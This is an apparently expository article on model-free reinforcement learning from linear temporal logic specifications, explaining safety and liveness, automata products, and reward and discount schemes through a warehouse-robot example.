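# Learning to follow temporal logic specifications without a world model

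## Safety, liveness and learning in an unknown environment

A temporal logic specification is a formula about how a system behaves over time, and every run of the system either satisfies it or violates it. Computer scientists first used such formulas to state what concurrent programs should do, and researchers now also use them to set tasks for agents that learn. These agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, observes what happens and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. The agent does not initially know how its environment responds to its actions, so it has to find out by acting which behaviour satisfies the formula.

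### A robot on a slippery floor

A robot moves around a warehouse floor divided into cells. It must keep returning to a delivery point, *a*, and must never enter a danger zone, *d*. Its state is the cell it occupies, and its actions are steps north, south, east and west. The floor is slippery, so a step east takes the robot east with probability 0.8, and north or south with probability 0.1 each. The transition probability T(*s*, *u*, *s′*) is the probability that taking action *u* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. The states, actions, transition probabilities and a rule for where the robot starts make up a Markov decision process, the standard description of an environment in reinforcement learning. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

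A policy assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. A robot that follows a policy forever produces a run, an infinite sequence of states and actions. Because the floor is slippery, one policy can produce many different runs.

The specification is written in terms of basic facts such as *a* and *d*, not cell coordinates, so a labelling function maps each state to the set of facts that are true there. The loading bay is labelled {*a*}, and ordinary floor is labelled with the empty set.

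Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "implies" (→). Alechina and Logan, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, define four of them over a run:

- X *p* ("next"): *p* is true one step from now. X ¬*d* means that the robot's next cell is outside the danger zone.
- F *p* ("eventually"): *p* is true now or at some later step. F *a* means at least one delivery.
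- G *p* ("always"): *p* is true now and at every later step. G ¬*d* means that the robot never enters the danger zone.
- *p* U *q* ("until"): *q* becomes true at some step, and *p* is true at every step before it. ¬*d* U *a* means that the robot reaches *a* and stays out of *d* on the way. Afterwards it may go where it likes.

The operators can be nested. G F *a* means that at every moment a visit to *a* still lies ahead, so the robot visits *a* infinitely often. The robot's whole specification is therefore G F *a* ∧ G ¬*d*. Swapping the two operators gives F G *a*, which is true when the robot eventually stays at *a* forever. A robot that parks at the delivery point also satisfies G F *a*, so an engineer who wants it to leave between deliveries has to add G F ¬*a*.

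Larger tasks combine such pieces. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an office robot that must visit two offices infinitely often, stay out of the conference room whenever it is occupied, and visit the break room at least once.

### When runs end

Training usually happens in finite episodes, and many real tasks are finite too. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, by De Giacomo and Vardi, shows how this can change what a formula means. G ¬*d* still requires the robot to stay out of *d* until the end. But G F *a* now requires that from every step, including the last, the robot visits *a* at that step or later. Since nothing follows the last step, the formula is equivalent to "the robot is at *a* when the run ends". A robot that makes a hundred deliveries to *a* but stops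 one cell away violates it, while a robot that idles until it enters *a* at the last step satisfies it. F G *a* is equivalent to the same condition.

The conditional form, G (*order* → F *a*), is still a sensible requirement on a finite run. It means that every order has a delivery at or after it, which is probably what the engineer had in mind.

"Next" also needs a definition at the last step, which has no successor. De Giacomo and Vardi make X *p* false there. *LeanLTL* (2025), a formalisation of these logics in the proof language Lean, has both a strong next, which is false at the end of a finite run, and a weak next, which is true there. The difference is easy to overlook, but it can change whether a run satisfies or violates a rule of the form G (*p* → X *q*).

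### Two kinds of requirement

The two halves of the robot's formula fail in different ways. If the robot enters *d*, an observer can identify the step at which it happened, and nothing the robot does later will repair the failure. But a thousand steps without a visit to *a* don't establish a failure, because the robot may still go there on the next step.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized this contrast in *Defining Liveness*, treating a property as a set of infinite runs. It is a safety property if every run outside the set has a finite beginning that cannot be continued to any run in the set. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be continued to some run in the set. G ¬*d* is a safety requirement and G F *a* is a liveness requirement.

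Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider's example is "until". A robot can violate ¬*d* U *a* in finite time by entering *d* before *a*, or it can wander forever without reaching *a*. The property splits into a safety part, "no *d* before the first *a*", and a liveness part, "eventually *a*". They proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

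Given a property P, a run becomes hopeless when it reaches a point from which no continuation can satisfy P. The safety part contains all runs that never become hopeless, and the liveness part contains P together with all runs that do. A run in both parts never becomes hopeless, so it must be in P. The second part is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in it. If the beginning can continue into P, that continuation is included, and if it cannot, the run is already hopeless, so every continuation is included.

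The distinction between safety and liveness determines what a learner can conclude from experience. A single step in which *d* holds proves that the robot has violated G ¬*d*, but no finite amount of data from a single run can prove that it has violated or satisfied G F *a*. Liveness requirements can also conflict even if each can be satisfied on its own. For example, no run satisfies both F G *a* and F G ¬*a*.

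Alpern and Schneider's definitions quantify over all sequences of states, including ones that a particular warehouse makes impossible. Suppose the floor has a one-way ramp down to a basement. Under the definitions, a robot in the basement can still go on to visit *a* infinitely often, even though the building makes this impossible. The basement is therefore a trap, but a robot that does not know the transition probabilities cannot tell this from the formula alone.

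### What the agent should maximise

On a slippery floor no policy may be able to guarantee the specification, so the natural target is a probability. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the chance that a run of that policy satisfies the formula. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, write it as an expected value,

$$J^{\varphi}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim D_\pi}\big[\,[\![\varphi]\!](\rho)\,\big],$$

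where π is the policy, ρ is a run drawn from the distribution D_π of runs that π produces, and ⟦φ⟧(ρ) is 1 if ρ satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. The learning problem is to find a policy for which this number is as large as possible.

In their example, an agent can try to reach a goal state by taking one of two actions. The first takes it straight to the goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a state it can't leave. The second takes it to a waiting state, from which it moves to the goal with some small probability ε at every step. The policy that takes the first action has satisfaction probability 0.5, while the policy that takes the second has satisfaction probability 1 however small ε is, because the agent reaches the goal sooner or later and "eventually" sets no deadline.

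If the robot has a 1% chance of slipping into *d* on each lap to the delivery point, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 laps and no chance of surviving forever. Its satisfaction probability is therefore zero, as it would be with a 50% risk per lap. Maximising satisfaction probability distinguishes between policies only if some route carries no lasting risk or the task ends.

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) defines a policy as satisfying a formula when its probability of doing so is greater than zero, so "satisfies" in the paper's results does not mean "satisfies with certainty".

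### One step of Q-learning

If the robot had the transition probabilities, it could compute a best policy without moving. Reinforcement learning replaces the computation with experience. The most familiar algorithm, Q-learning, keeps a number Q(*s*, *u*) for each state and action, an estimate of the total future reward from taking *u* in *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

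$$Q(s,u) \leftarrow Q(s,u) + \mu\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(s',u') - Q(s,u)\,\big].$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the state in which the agent ended up, and μ is the learning rate.

Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for arriving at *a*, with γ = 0.9 and μ = 0.5. The robot is just west of *a*, and its current estimate for stepping east is 2. It steps east, reaches *a* and receives the reward. The best entry at *a* is 4, so this attempt gives a value of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. That is 2.6 above the old estimate, and the robot raises the estimate by half the difference, to 3.3. The next time it tries to step east from the same cell, it slips sideways into a cell whose best entry is 1 and receives no reward. This attempt gives a value of 0.9, so the estimate falls to 2.1. Over many attempts, each outcome affects the estimate in proportion to how often it occurs, 0.8 to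 0.1 to 0.1, though the robot never stores those probabilities.

With finitely many states and actions, and mild conditions on the learning rate, the estimates converge to the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. For the delivery robot, that includes every step that leads into *d*. Alechina and Logan remark that trying unsafe actions is acceptable in a simulation but not in reality. The reward in this example also doesn't match the formula, because it is given for arriving at *a* and doesn't account for *d*. Choosing rewards whose best policy is also best for the specification is a separate problem.

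### Four meanings of "no world model"

A world model predicts the next state from the current state and action. Papers that claim not to use one can differ widely in what they allow the agent.

At one extreme someone hands over the transition probabilities. The robot's problem is then one of planning, and nobody would call it model-free.

A simulator gives the agent less information than known transition probabilities would, because it returns only a sampled next state. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, count this as a model, which they call a "sample model", because the agent can use it to predict. Jothimurugan and colleagues instead treat a simulator as a standard part of the reinforcement learning setup. Their simulator can take a step or reset to a starting state, and it may be the physical robot. It also matters what the agent can undo. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2020),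 in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish reversible access, where the agent can try several futures from the same state, from irreversible access, where it must continue from wherever each move leads. A simulator with a reset lies in between, because the robot can return to a starting state but not to an arbitrary earlier one, such as the moment before it slipped.

In the third situation, the agent starts without a model and builds one. The simplest way is to count how often each action leads to each outcome. If the robot has tried to step east from some cell 50 times and reached the cell to the east 41 times, it estimates that probability as 0.82. It then plans with these estimates. This is model-based learning, even though the environment was unknown at the start.

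The fourth situation, in which the agent learns only action values or a policy, as in Q-learning, is the only one that is "model-free". Hasanbeig and colleagues used this approach for LTL because earlier methods had to learn a model before planning on it. In their benchmarks, skipping the model-learning stage cut the number of iterations by about a factor of ten. Skipping it does not always save iterations, and Moerland and colleagues list data efficiency among the main benefits of learning a model. They also note that the border between the two approaches is blurry, since storing and replaying past transitions is close to keeping a table of counts.

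The border may be blurrier still for capable agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that takes goals as input, each goal a sequence of up to *n* subgoals in LTL, and that succeeds on all of them with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability. They proved that an observer can recover the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

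$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,T(1-T)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}},$$

where T is the true probability. The observer offers the agent either-or goals and notes which alternative it pursues, since a competent agent goes for the likelier one. For the robot's 0.8 chance of moving as intended, with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.08 at *n* = 51 and about 0.04 at *n* = 201. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion for less general agents.

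The theorem does not imply that the delivery robot has a world model. The robot learns to satisfy one formula, whereas the theorem is about agents that handle a wide range of goals. Richens and colleagues showed that an observer can recover nothing useful from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. They also assume that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes traps such as the basement. But "model-free" describes how an agent learned, and a sufficiently general agent that learned this way may still have a model.

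### What a model-free agent still receives

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities still knows its available actions and can observe its state. It also has the specification, so software can track the current run's progress through it. The environment can usually be reset as well.

The learner also has the labelling function, which helps more than it may seem to. Someone has to decide which states count as *d*, and on a real robot a sensor or classifier has to detect them. But the function labels only the robot's current state. The robot can identify the danger zone once it arrives, but it can't tell from the labels beforehand that a step east from the neighbouring cell leads there one time in ten.

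### Why write a formula at all

Although the agent ultimately learns from rewards, an engineer who writes them directly can easily get them wrong. Alechina and Logan describe a simulated boat race in which the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The agent learned to shuttle back and forth on one tile and never went round the course. An LTL specification instead sets the order of the tiles, with clauses such as G (*up* → X (¬*up* U *right*)). This clause means that after reaching the upward arrow, the boat may not touch it again until it has reached the rightward one.

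Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to using a reward function both to define the task and to guide the learner towards it, since adjusting it for one purpose can make it worse for the other. A formula only defines the task. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a formula has an exact meaning, so one can at least ask whether a given policy satisfies it.

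An ordinary reward function, which depends only on the current state and action, cannot express some tasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of going from *s* to *t* and back to *s*. In the same corridor cell, the agent should step towards *t* on the way out and towards *s* on the way back. The task can be written as a one-line formula, but the agent still has to remember which leg it is on to carry it out.

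## From a formula to a memory the agent can carry

Suppose a junction in the warehouse has a parcel shelf to the east and a one-way exit to the west. The floor is dry here, so every step goes in the chosen direction. The robot starts at the junction and must visit the shelf exactly once, come back and leave by the exit. It should step east the first time and west the second, but a policy that depends only on the cell must use the same probabilities on both visits. If the policy steps east with probability *x*, the robot succeeds with probability *x*(1 − *x*), which is at most 1/4. A robot that remembers whether it has been to the shelf can succeed every time.

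This robot needs only one bit of memory. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, describe the general case, in which a policy has a finite set of memory states and two rules. An update rule takes the current memory state and the latest label and returns the next memory state. An action rule chooses an action based on the environment state and the memory state. The agent must learn the action rule, but software can derive the update rule from the formula before training.

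### An automaton for the delivery robot

For G F *a* ∧ G ¬*d*, the update rule is an automaton with three states. It starts in q₀ and reads one label per step, beginning with the label of the robot's first cell.

| Current state | Label has neither *a* nor *d* | Label has *a* but not *d* | Label has *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₀: not at *a* | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ |
| q₁: at *a* (accepting) | q₀ | q₁ | q₂ |
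| q₂: has entered *d* | q₂ | q₂ | q₂ |

Suppose the robot's first eight cells have the labels ∅, ∅, {*a*}, ∅, {*a*}, ∅, {*d*}, {*a*}. The automaton moves through q₀, q₀, q₁, q₀, q₁, q₀, q₂, q₂. The last delivery makes no difference, because no label leads out of q₂.

Under Büchi acceptance, the automaton accepts a run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. This condition covers both halves of the formula, because a run that visits q₁ infinitely often makes infinitely many deliveries, and a robot that has entered *d* can never return to q₁. The time between visits doesn't matter. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) compare a policy that is sure to make progress every ten steps with one that makes progress at every step but has a 50% chance of never being accepted. The slower policy is better. The researchers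 mark transitions instead of states as accepting, so their automaton for the same formula needs only two states.

### Learning on pairs

The agent learns on the product, whose states are pairs of an environment state *s* and an automaton state *q*. If L is the labelling function and δ is the table above, the product has the transition probabilities

$$T^{\times}\big((s,q),u,(s',q')\big) = \begin{cases} T(s,u,s') & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

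The definition contains T, but the agent can learn on the product without knowing T. Suppose the robot steps east and reaches *s′*. The labelling function gives the label of *s′*, the table gives *q′*, and Q-learning corrects the entry for taking *u* in (*s*, *q*), as it did for single cells. Hasanbeig and colleagues call this building the product "on the fly", because the software tracks only the current pair. With this automaton, a floor of 1,000 cells has up to 3,000 pairs, but the agent needs entries only for the pairs it has reached.

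In the product, the junction before the shelf visit and the junction after it are different states, so the robot can learn a different action for each without any further memory. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, point out that for the main types of automaton in this field, there is always a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state of the product.

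The software can recognise from the automaton alone that every pair containing q₂ is a trap. The basement at the bottom of the one-way ramp is also a trap, but the automaton is still in q₀ there, so the agent has to discover that trap from experience.

### The trouble with Rabin automata

The three-state automaton is deterministic, meaning that a state and a label always lead to exactly one next state. Some formulas, such as F G *a* ("eventually stay at *a* forever"), have no deterministic automaton with Büchi acceptance. Suppose F G *a* had one. If the robot stays at *a*, the automaton must reach an accepting state after finitely many steps. If the robot then steps away once and returns, it could still stay at *a* forever, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. If the robot steps away and returns each time this happens, it leaves *a* infinitely often, but the automaton also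 visits accepting states infinitely often and wrongly accepts the run.

A Rabin automaton avoids the problem with a richer acceptance condition. It has a list of pairs, each with a set of good states and a set of bad states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits good states infinitely often and bad states only finitely often. A single pair is enough for F G *a*, with "at *a*" good and "away from *a*" bad. Every LTL formula has a deterministic Rabin automaton.

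In *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*, Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) turned this condition into rewards. For a given pair, the agent receives a positive reward in good states, a negative one in bad states and none elsewhere. The agent trains once per pair, and the engineer then checks whether any of the resulting policies satisfies the formula with probability 1. The paper states a theorem that this method finds such a policy whenever one exists, provided that the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1. The algorithm also estimates transition probabilities, so it is not strictly model-free.

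Hahn and colleagues refuted the theorem with a floor of four cells arranged in a square. The robot starts in one cell. The two adjacent cells are labeled *g₀* and *g₁*, and the opposite cell is labeled *b*. The robot can either rest or go, and going moves it to one of the two cells adjacent to its current one, each with probability 1/2. The specification is (F G *g₀* ∨ F G *g₁*) ∧ G ¬*b*, so the robot must eventually stay in either *g₀* or *g₁* and never enter *b*. It can do this with certainty by going once and then resting wherever it lands.

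The Rabin automaton has one pair for settling at *g₀* and one for settling at *g₁*. Suppose the agent trains on the rewards for *g₀* and the robot lands on *g₁*. As far as this pair is concerned, resting at *g₁* forever is as much a failure as entering *b*, so the robot has nothing to lose by going again. Half the time it returns to the start, and half the time it enters *b*. Its chance V of reaching *g₀* from the start therefore satisfies

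$$V = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,V,$$

which gives V = 2/3. By symmetry, training on the rewards for *g₁* gives 2/3 as well. Neither policy satisfies the specification with probability 1, although a very simple policy does. The method fails because it fixes the pair before training, while the right pair depends on where the robot happens to land.

Choosing different rewards wouldn't have fixed the method. In a 2022 paper, Hahn and colleagues proved that no assignment of rewards based only on the automaton's state and the latest label works for all Rabin automata, if the agent maximises discounted or average reward. Take the formula F G *g₀* ∨ F G *g₁* and an environment in which the agent can choose its next label freely. Always choosing *g₀* is optimal, and so is always choosing *g₁*. With discounted or average reward, if two such policies are optimal, then choosing between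 them by coin toss at every step must be optimal too. But an agent that does this will, with probability 1, keep switching between *g₀* and *g₁* forever, which violates the formula.

### Guessing with an extra action

Büchi automata can express every LTL formula if they are allowed to be nondeterministic, meaning that a state and a label can lead to several possible next states. Such an automaton accepts a run if some sequence of choices visits accepting states infinitely often. But an agent has to make these choices as it goes, and the right one may depend on what happens later.

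Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), in *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, give the extreme example of an automaton that must guess whether the next letter will be *a* or *b*. It accepts every sequence, because some series of guesses is correct for each one. But if a fair coin decides the letters, the probability of guessing correctly forever is zero. An agent learning on the product of this automaton and the environment would therefore estimate the probability of satisfying the specification as zero, even though every sequence satisfies it.

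An automaton is "good for MDPs" if, in every Markov decision process, the highest probability of an accepting run in the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the specification. With a nondeterministic automaton, the first probability can be lower than the second but never higher, because every accepting run in the product satisfies the specification.

Limit-deterministic Büchi automata usually meet this condition. They have an initial part with no accepting states and a deterministic part that contains all of them, and the agent guesses when to cross from one to the other. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, draws one for a specification that, in the warehouse example, becomes F G *a* ∧ G ¬*d*, which requires the robot to park at *a* and never enter *d*. The automaton stays in its initial state as long as the robot avoids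 *d*. In the product, the agent has an extra action, which we can call "commit", that leaves the robot where it is and moves the automaton to the accepting state. From then on, any label that lacks *a* or contains *d* leads to a state that the automaton cannot leave.

If the robot commits far from *a*, its next step ruins the run, but it loses nothing by stopping at *a* and waiting a while before it commits. Q-learning keeps a value for "commit" in each pair where that action is available, just as it does for a step north, so the agent needs no special procedure for deciding when to commit.

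On the four-cell floor, the agent can go once and observe where it has landed before guessing "*g₀* forever" or "*g₁* forever". Hahn and colleagues used limit-deterministic automata to train an agent that satisfied the four-cell specification with probability 1.

A longer formula requires more guessing. In Sickert, Esparza and colleagues' construction from *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, the guess is a set of "always" subformulas that will hold from some point on, and the deterministic part checks it. The number of possible guesses can be exponential, and a wrong guess can't be corrected. This hardly matters to a program that knows the transition probabilities, because it can work backwards from the accepting part to the right guess. A learner has to try the guesses out, so Hahn and colleagues designed "slim" automata, which are good for MDPs but never offer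 more than two choices at a time. Their experiments also suggested that agents learn better on automata that let them correct a wrong choice later.

### Reward machines and rewritten formulas

A reward machine is another kind of finite memory. Like an automaton, it reads labels and changes state, but it also outputs a numerical reward for the agent at every step. A machine for carrying parcels from a shelf to *a* needs two states, "empty" and "loaded". Reaching the shelf changes "empty" to "loaded" and gives a reward of 0. Reaching *a* while "loaded" gives a reward of 1 and changes the state back to "empty", while reaching *a* when already "empty" gives 0.

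An engineer can write such a machine without a formula. Deriving one from a formula is harder, because the policies that earn the most reward must also be the most likely to satisfy the formula, whatever the transition probabilities are. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that this is impossible with discounted rewards, even when the task is only to reach a goal. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that it is always possible with long-run average reward.

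The agent can also carry the formula itself and rewrite it after each step, so that it states only what remains to be done. This is called progression. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL*, use a short list of rules for it. The rule for "until" is

$$\mathrm{prog}(\sigma,\ \varphi\,\mathrm{U}\,\psi) = \mathrm{prog}(\sigma,\psi) \lor \big(\mathrm{prog}(\sigma,\varphi) \land \varphi\,\mathrm{U}\,\psi\big),$$

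where σ is the current label. A basic fact becomes "true" if it is in the label and "false" if it is not. Take ¬*d* U *a*. On ordinary floor, *a* becomes "false" and ¬*d* becomes "true", which leaves ¬*d* U *a* unchanged. At *a* the whole formula becomes "true", and at *d* it becomes "false". The run satisfies the old formula from the current step exactly when it satisfies the new one from the next step, so nothing is lost.

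Progression works less well for the delivery robot. Any label without *d* turns G F *a* ∧ G ¬*d* back into itself after simplification, so the formula is the same for a robot that delivers constantly and one that never moves. Only a visit to *d* would change it. The automaton distinguishes these robots because it has separate states for being at *a* and being elsewhere. Toro Icarte and colleagues restrict their method to "co-safe" formulas, which a run can satisfy conclusively in finitely many steps.

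### How large the automaton can get

Translating a formula of length *n* into a nondeterministic automaton can increase its size exponentially, and making that automaton deterministic can increase it exponentially again. *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata* proves that some formulas require both increases, so the number of states can grow as $2^{2^{\Theta(n)}}$. The value of $2^{2^n}$ is 256 when *n* is 3 and about 4.3 billion when *n* is 5. The construction in *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2024) can also produce up to $2^n$ Rabin pairs, and the method of Sadigh and colleagues would need a separate training run for each. Limit-deterministic automata also have a doubly exponential worst case, although Hasanbeig and colleagues note that a single exponential is enough when no "until" occurs inside an "always".

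A formula's length alone is a poor guide to the size of its automaton. According to *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas*, the smallest Büchi automaton for visiting each of *n* places at least once has $2^n$ states, while the smallest for visiting each of them infinitely often has only *n* + 1. For ten places, the automata have 1,024 and 11 states. In the one-off task, the robot may visit the places in any order, so the automaton has to record which ones are left. In the endless task, the automaton can wait for place 1, then place 2 and so on, then start again. If the robot passes place 7 early, the automaton can ignore it, because the robot has to come back anyway.

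The automata in published experiments are usually small. Of the 21 tasks on which Hahn and colleagues tested their method, 20 needed at most nine automaton states and the other needed 25. But each added state can give the agent another copy of the floor to learn about. Shao reduces this extra learning by using the known automaton. After the robot takes one real step, software can compute what the same step would have done from every other automaton state, and the agent learns from these imagined steps as well.

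## From satisfaction to reward

The automaton tracks progress, but Q-learning needs a numerical reward after every step, and satisfaction is a single yes or no for an infinite run. One option is to give the agent a reward of 1 each time the automaton visits an accepting state. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it collects infinitely many of these rewards. But the agent maximises their discounted sum, which depends on how soon and how often they arrive, and neither affects whether the run satisfies the formula.

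Suppose the robot must choose between two routes. A risky room works out half the time. If it does, the automaton accepts at every step from then on, and if it doesn't, the robot falls into a trap and the automaton never accepts. A safe corridor works out 90% of the time, but the automaton then accepts only at every tenth step. The corridor is the better choice, with satisfaction probability 0.9 against 0.5. With a reward of 1 per acceptance and a discount factor of 0.9, the two routes score

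$$\text{room: } \frac{0.5}{1-0.9} = 5, \qquad \text{corridor: } \frac{0.9}{1-0.9^{10}} \approx 1.38,$$

so the agent learns to gamble on the room.

Raising the discount factor towards 1 makes the agent more patient but makes this mistake worse. At 0.99 the room scores 50 and the corridor 9.4. As the factor approaches 1, the ratio of the scores approaches the ratio of the average rewards per step, which are 0.5 for the room and 0.09 for the corridor. Hahn and colleagues used a similar example to show that maximising average reward can also pick the wrong route. A discount factor below about 0.44 favours the corridor, but only because the score then depends mostly on the first acceptance. Such a factor would also rank a route that accepts once and then fails above one that starts accepting later and never stops.

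### Ending the run with a prize

Hahn and colleagues instead put the only reward in an extra sink state. At every acceptance, the run moves to the sink and ends with probability 1 − ζ, or continues as before with probability ζ. The agent's score is its probability of ever reaching the sink. A run that accepts infinitely often gets there with probability 1, however long the gaps between acceptances, so the corridor scores 0.9 and the room 0.5.

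The value of ζ matters when a run accepts many times before it fails. Suppose in the bad half of cases, the floor of the risky room holds for 200 acceptances and then gives way. With ζ = 0.99, the chance of reaching the sink during those 200 acceptances is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87. The room's total score rises to 0.93, so the agent prefers the room to the corridor. With ζ = 0.999, the room scores 0.59, and the agent correctly chooses the corridor.

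The general relation is

$$a \;\le\; p(\zeta) \;\le\; a + (1-\zeta)\,f,$$

where *a* is a policy's satisfaction probability, *p*(ζ) is its score, and *f* is the expected number of acceptances before the run settles into its final pattern, good or bad. The agent is therefore sure to choose correctly if (1 − ζ) *f* is smaller than the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policy and the next best, for the largest *f* of any policy. Here *f* is 100 for the room, because half of the runs accept 200 times before they settle, and the gap is 0.4, so any ζ above 0.996 is enough. Hahn and colleagues proved that such a threshold exists in every finite environment. Computing it takes the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't have.

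If some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory. In practice, the scores of different policies may be too close to tell apart. After a chain of twenty acceptances that leads to failure, an agent with ζ = 0.5 has already reached the sink with probability 0.999999. This was tested by running Q-learning for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps in an environment with 41 states. One chain of states accepts throughout and then fails, while another accepts only at its end but does so forever. At low values of ζ, Q-learning assigned the two chains equal values. The resulting policy chose between them at random and satisfied the formula half the time. As ζ approached 1, the probability of satisfying the formula rose abruptly to 1.

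A high ζ makes learning slow. With ζ = 0.999, the agent reaches the sink after 1,000 acceptances on average, which takes about 10,000 steps in the corridor, so an 80-step episode would nearly always end without reward. Denser rewards along the way can speed up learning if they leave the best policy unchanged.

### Two discount factors

The agent can also receive a guaranteed reward of 1 − ζ at every acceptance, instead of a 1 − ζ chance of a reward of 1. Each acceptance then multiplies all later rewards by ζ. The expected score is the same, but rewards arrive regularly.

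Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a scheme of this form. It has one discount factor for accepting states and another for all other states:

$$R(s) = \begin{cases} 1-\gamma_B & s \text{ accepting} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad \Gamma(s) = \begin{cases} \gamma_B & s \text{ accepting} \\ \gamma & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

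If γ were 1, time between acceptances would not reduce the return, and every satisfying run would have a return of (1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. But Q-learning can get stuck without discounting. Suppose two cells of ordinary floor lead only to each other, and their estimates both start at 1. Each update computes 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the estimates stay at 1 although the true value is 0. Bozkurt and colleagues therefore keep γ slightly below 1, which gives Q-learning a unique solution to converge to.

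The corridor then loses a little value in each gap of nine steps, and its score is

$$0.9 \times \frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\,\gamma^{9}}.$$

The room scores 0.5 whatever the factors are, if its failing runs never accept. The corridor's score depends heavily on them:

| γ_B | γ | Room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
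| 0.99 | 0.99999 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The original error returns when both factors are 0.99, and again in the last row, where γ_B is closer to 1 but γ has not increased to match. The error depends on the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B), because a gap of *n* steps divides the value of a satisfying run by roughly 1 + *n* times this ratio. Bozkurt and colleagues proved that if both factors approach 1 and the ratio approaches 0, the value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability. Once γ exceeds some threshold, the policy with the highest value is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

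This threshold also depends on the environment. If the corridor accepted only at every thousandth step, it would score about 0.09 with γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, and the agent would choose the room again. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* points out that, in general, choosing a suitable discount factor in advance requires some knowledge of the transition probabilities.

In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues set γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.99999. One test used a small grid as slippery as the warehouse floor. The robot had to settle in one of two safe areas without ever entering an unsafe cell. From one corner, the shortest route had a 0.2 probability of entering an unsafe cell. After 100,000 episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that satisfied the formula with probability 1. The learned values also estimated the probability of satisfying the formula from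 each cell, unlike values under the simple reward of 1 per acceptance.

A γ this close to 1 slows learning. If the agent updated all its estimates once, using exact averages over the outcomes, the largest error would be guaranteed to shrink to at most γ times its previous size. With γ at 0.99999, halving the error could take about 69,000 such updates. Kazemi and colleagues add that many algorithms also become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1.

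### Discounting only at acceptances

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) removes the discount between acceptances. The agent receives 1 in each accepting state, and later rewards shrink by a factor of γ only when the run passes through such a state. The reward for the third acceptance is γ², whether it comes at step 3 or step 3,000. With γ = 0.9, the factor that caused the original mistake, the room now scores 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 and the corridor 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.

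Hahn and Bozkurt's theorems say that the agent's choice is correct beyond an unknown threshold. Voloshin and colleagues instead bound the loss for every γ. The policy that maximises their score has a satisfaction probability within

$$2\,m\,\log(1/\gamma)$$

of the best possible, where *m* is the largest expected number of acceptances, over all policies, in runs that go on to fail. For the room whose floor gives way after 200 acceptances, *m* is 200. With γ = 0.9999 the loss is at most 0.04. With γ = 0.99 the bound is about 4, which says nothing about a probability.

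With finitely many states and actions, *m* is finite, because the agent needs to consider only finitely many policies. With a continuous range of policies, *m* may be infinite. Suppose the robot can pass the danger zone at any distance, and its risk of slipping in falls towards zero as the distance grows. Some policies fail after 100 laps on average, others after a million, with no upper limit. Voloshin and colleagues point out that no practical amount of observation would distinguish the longest-lasting of these policies from one that never fails.

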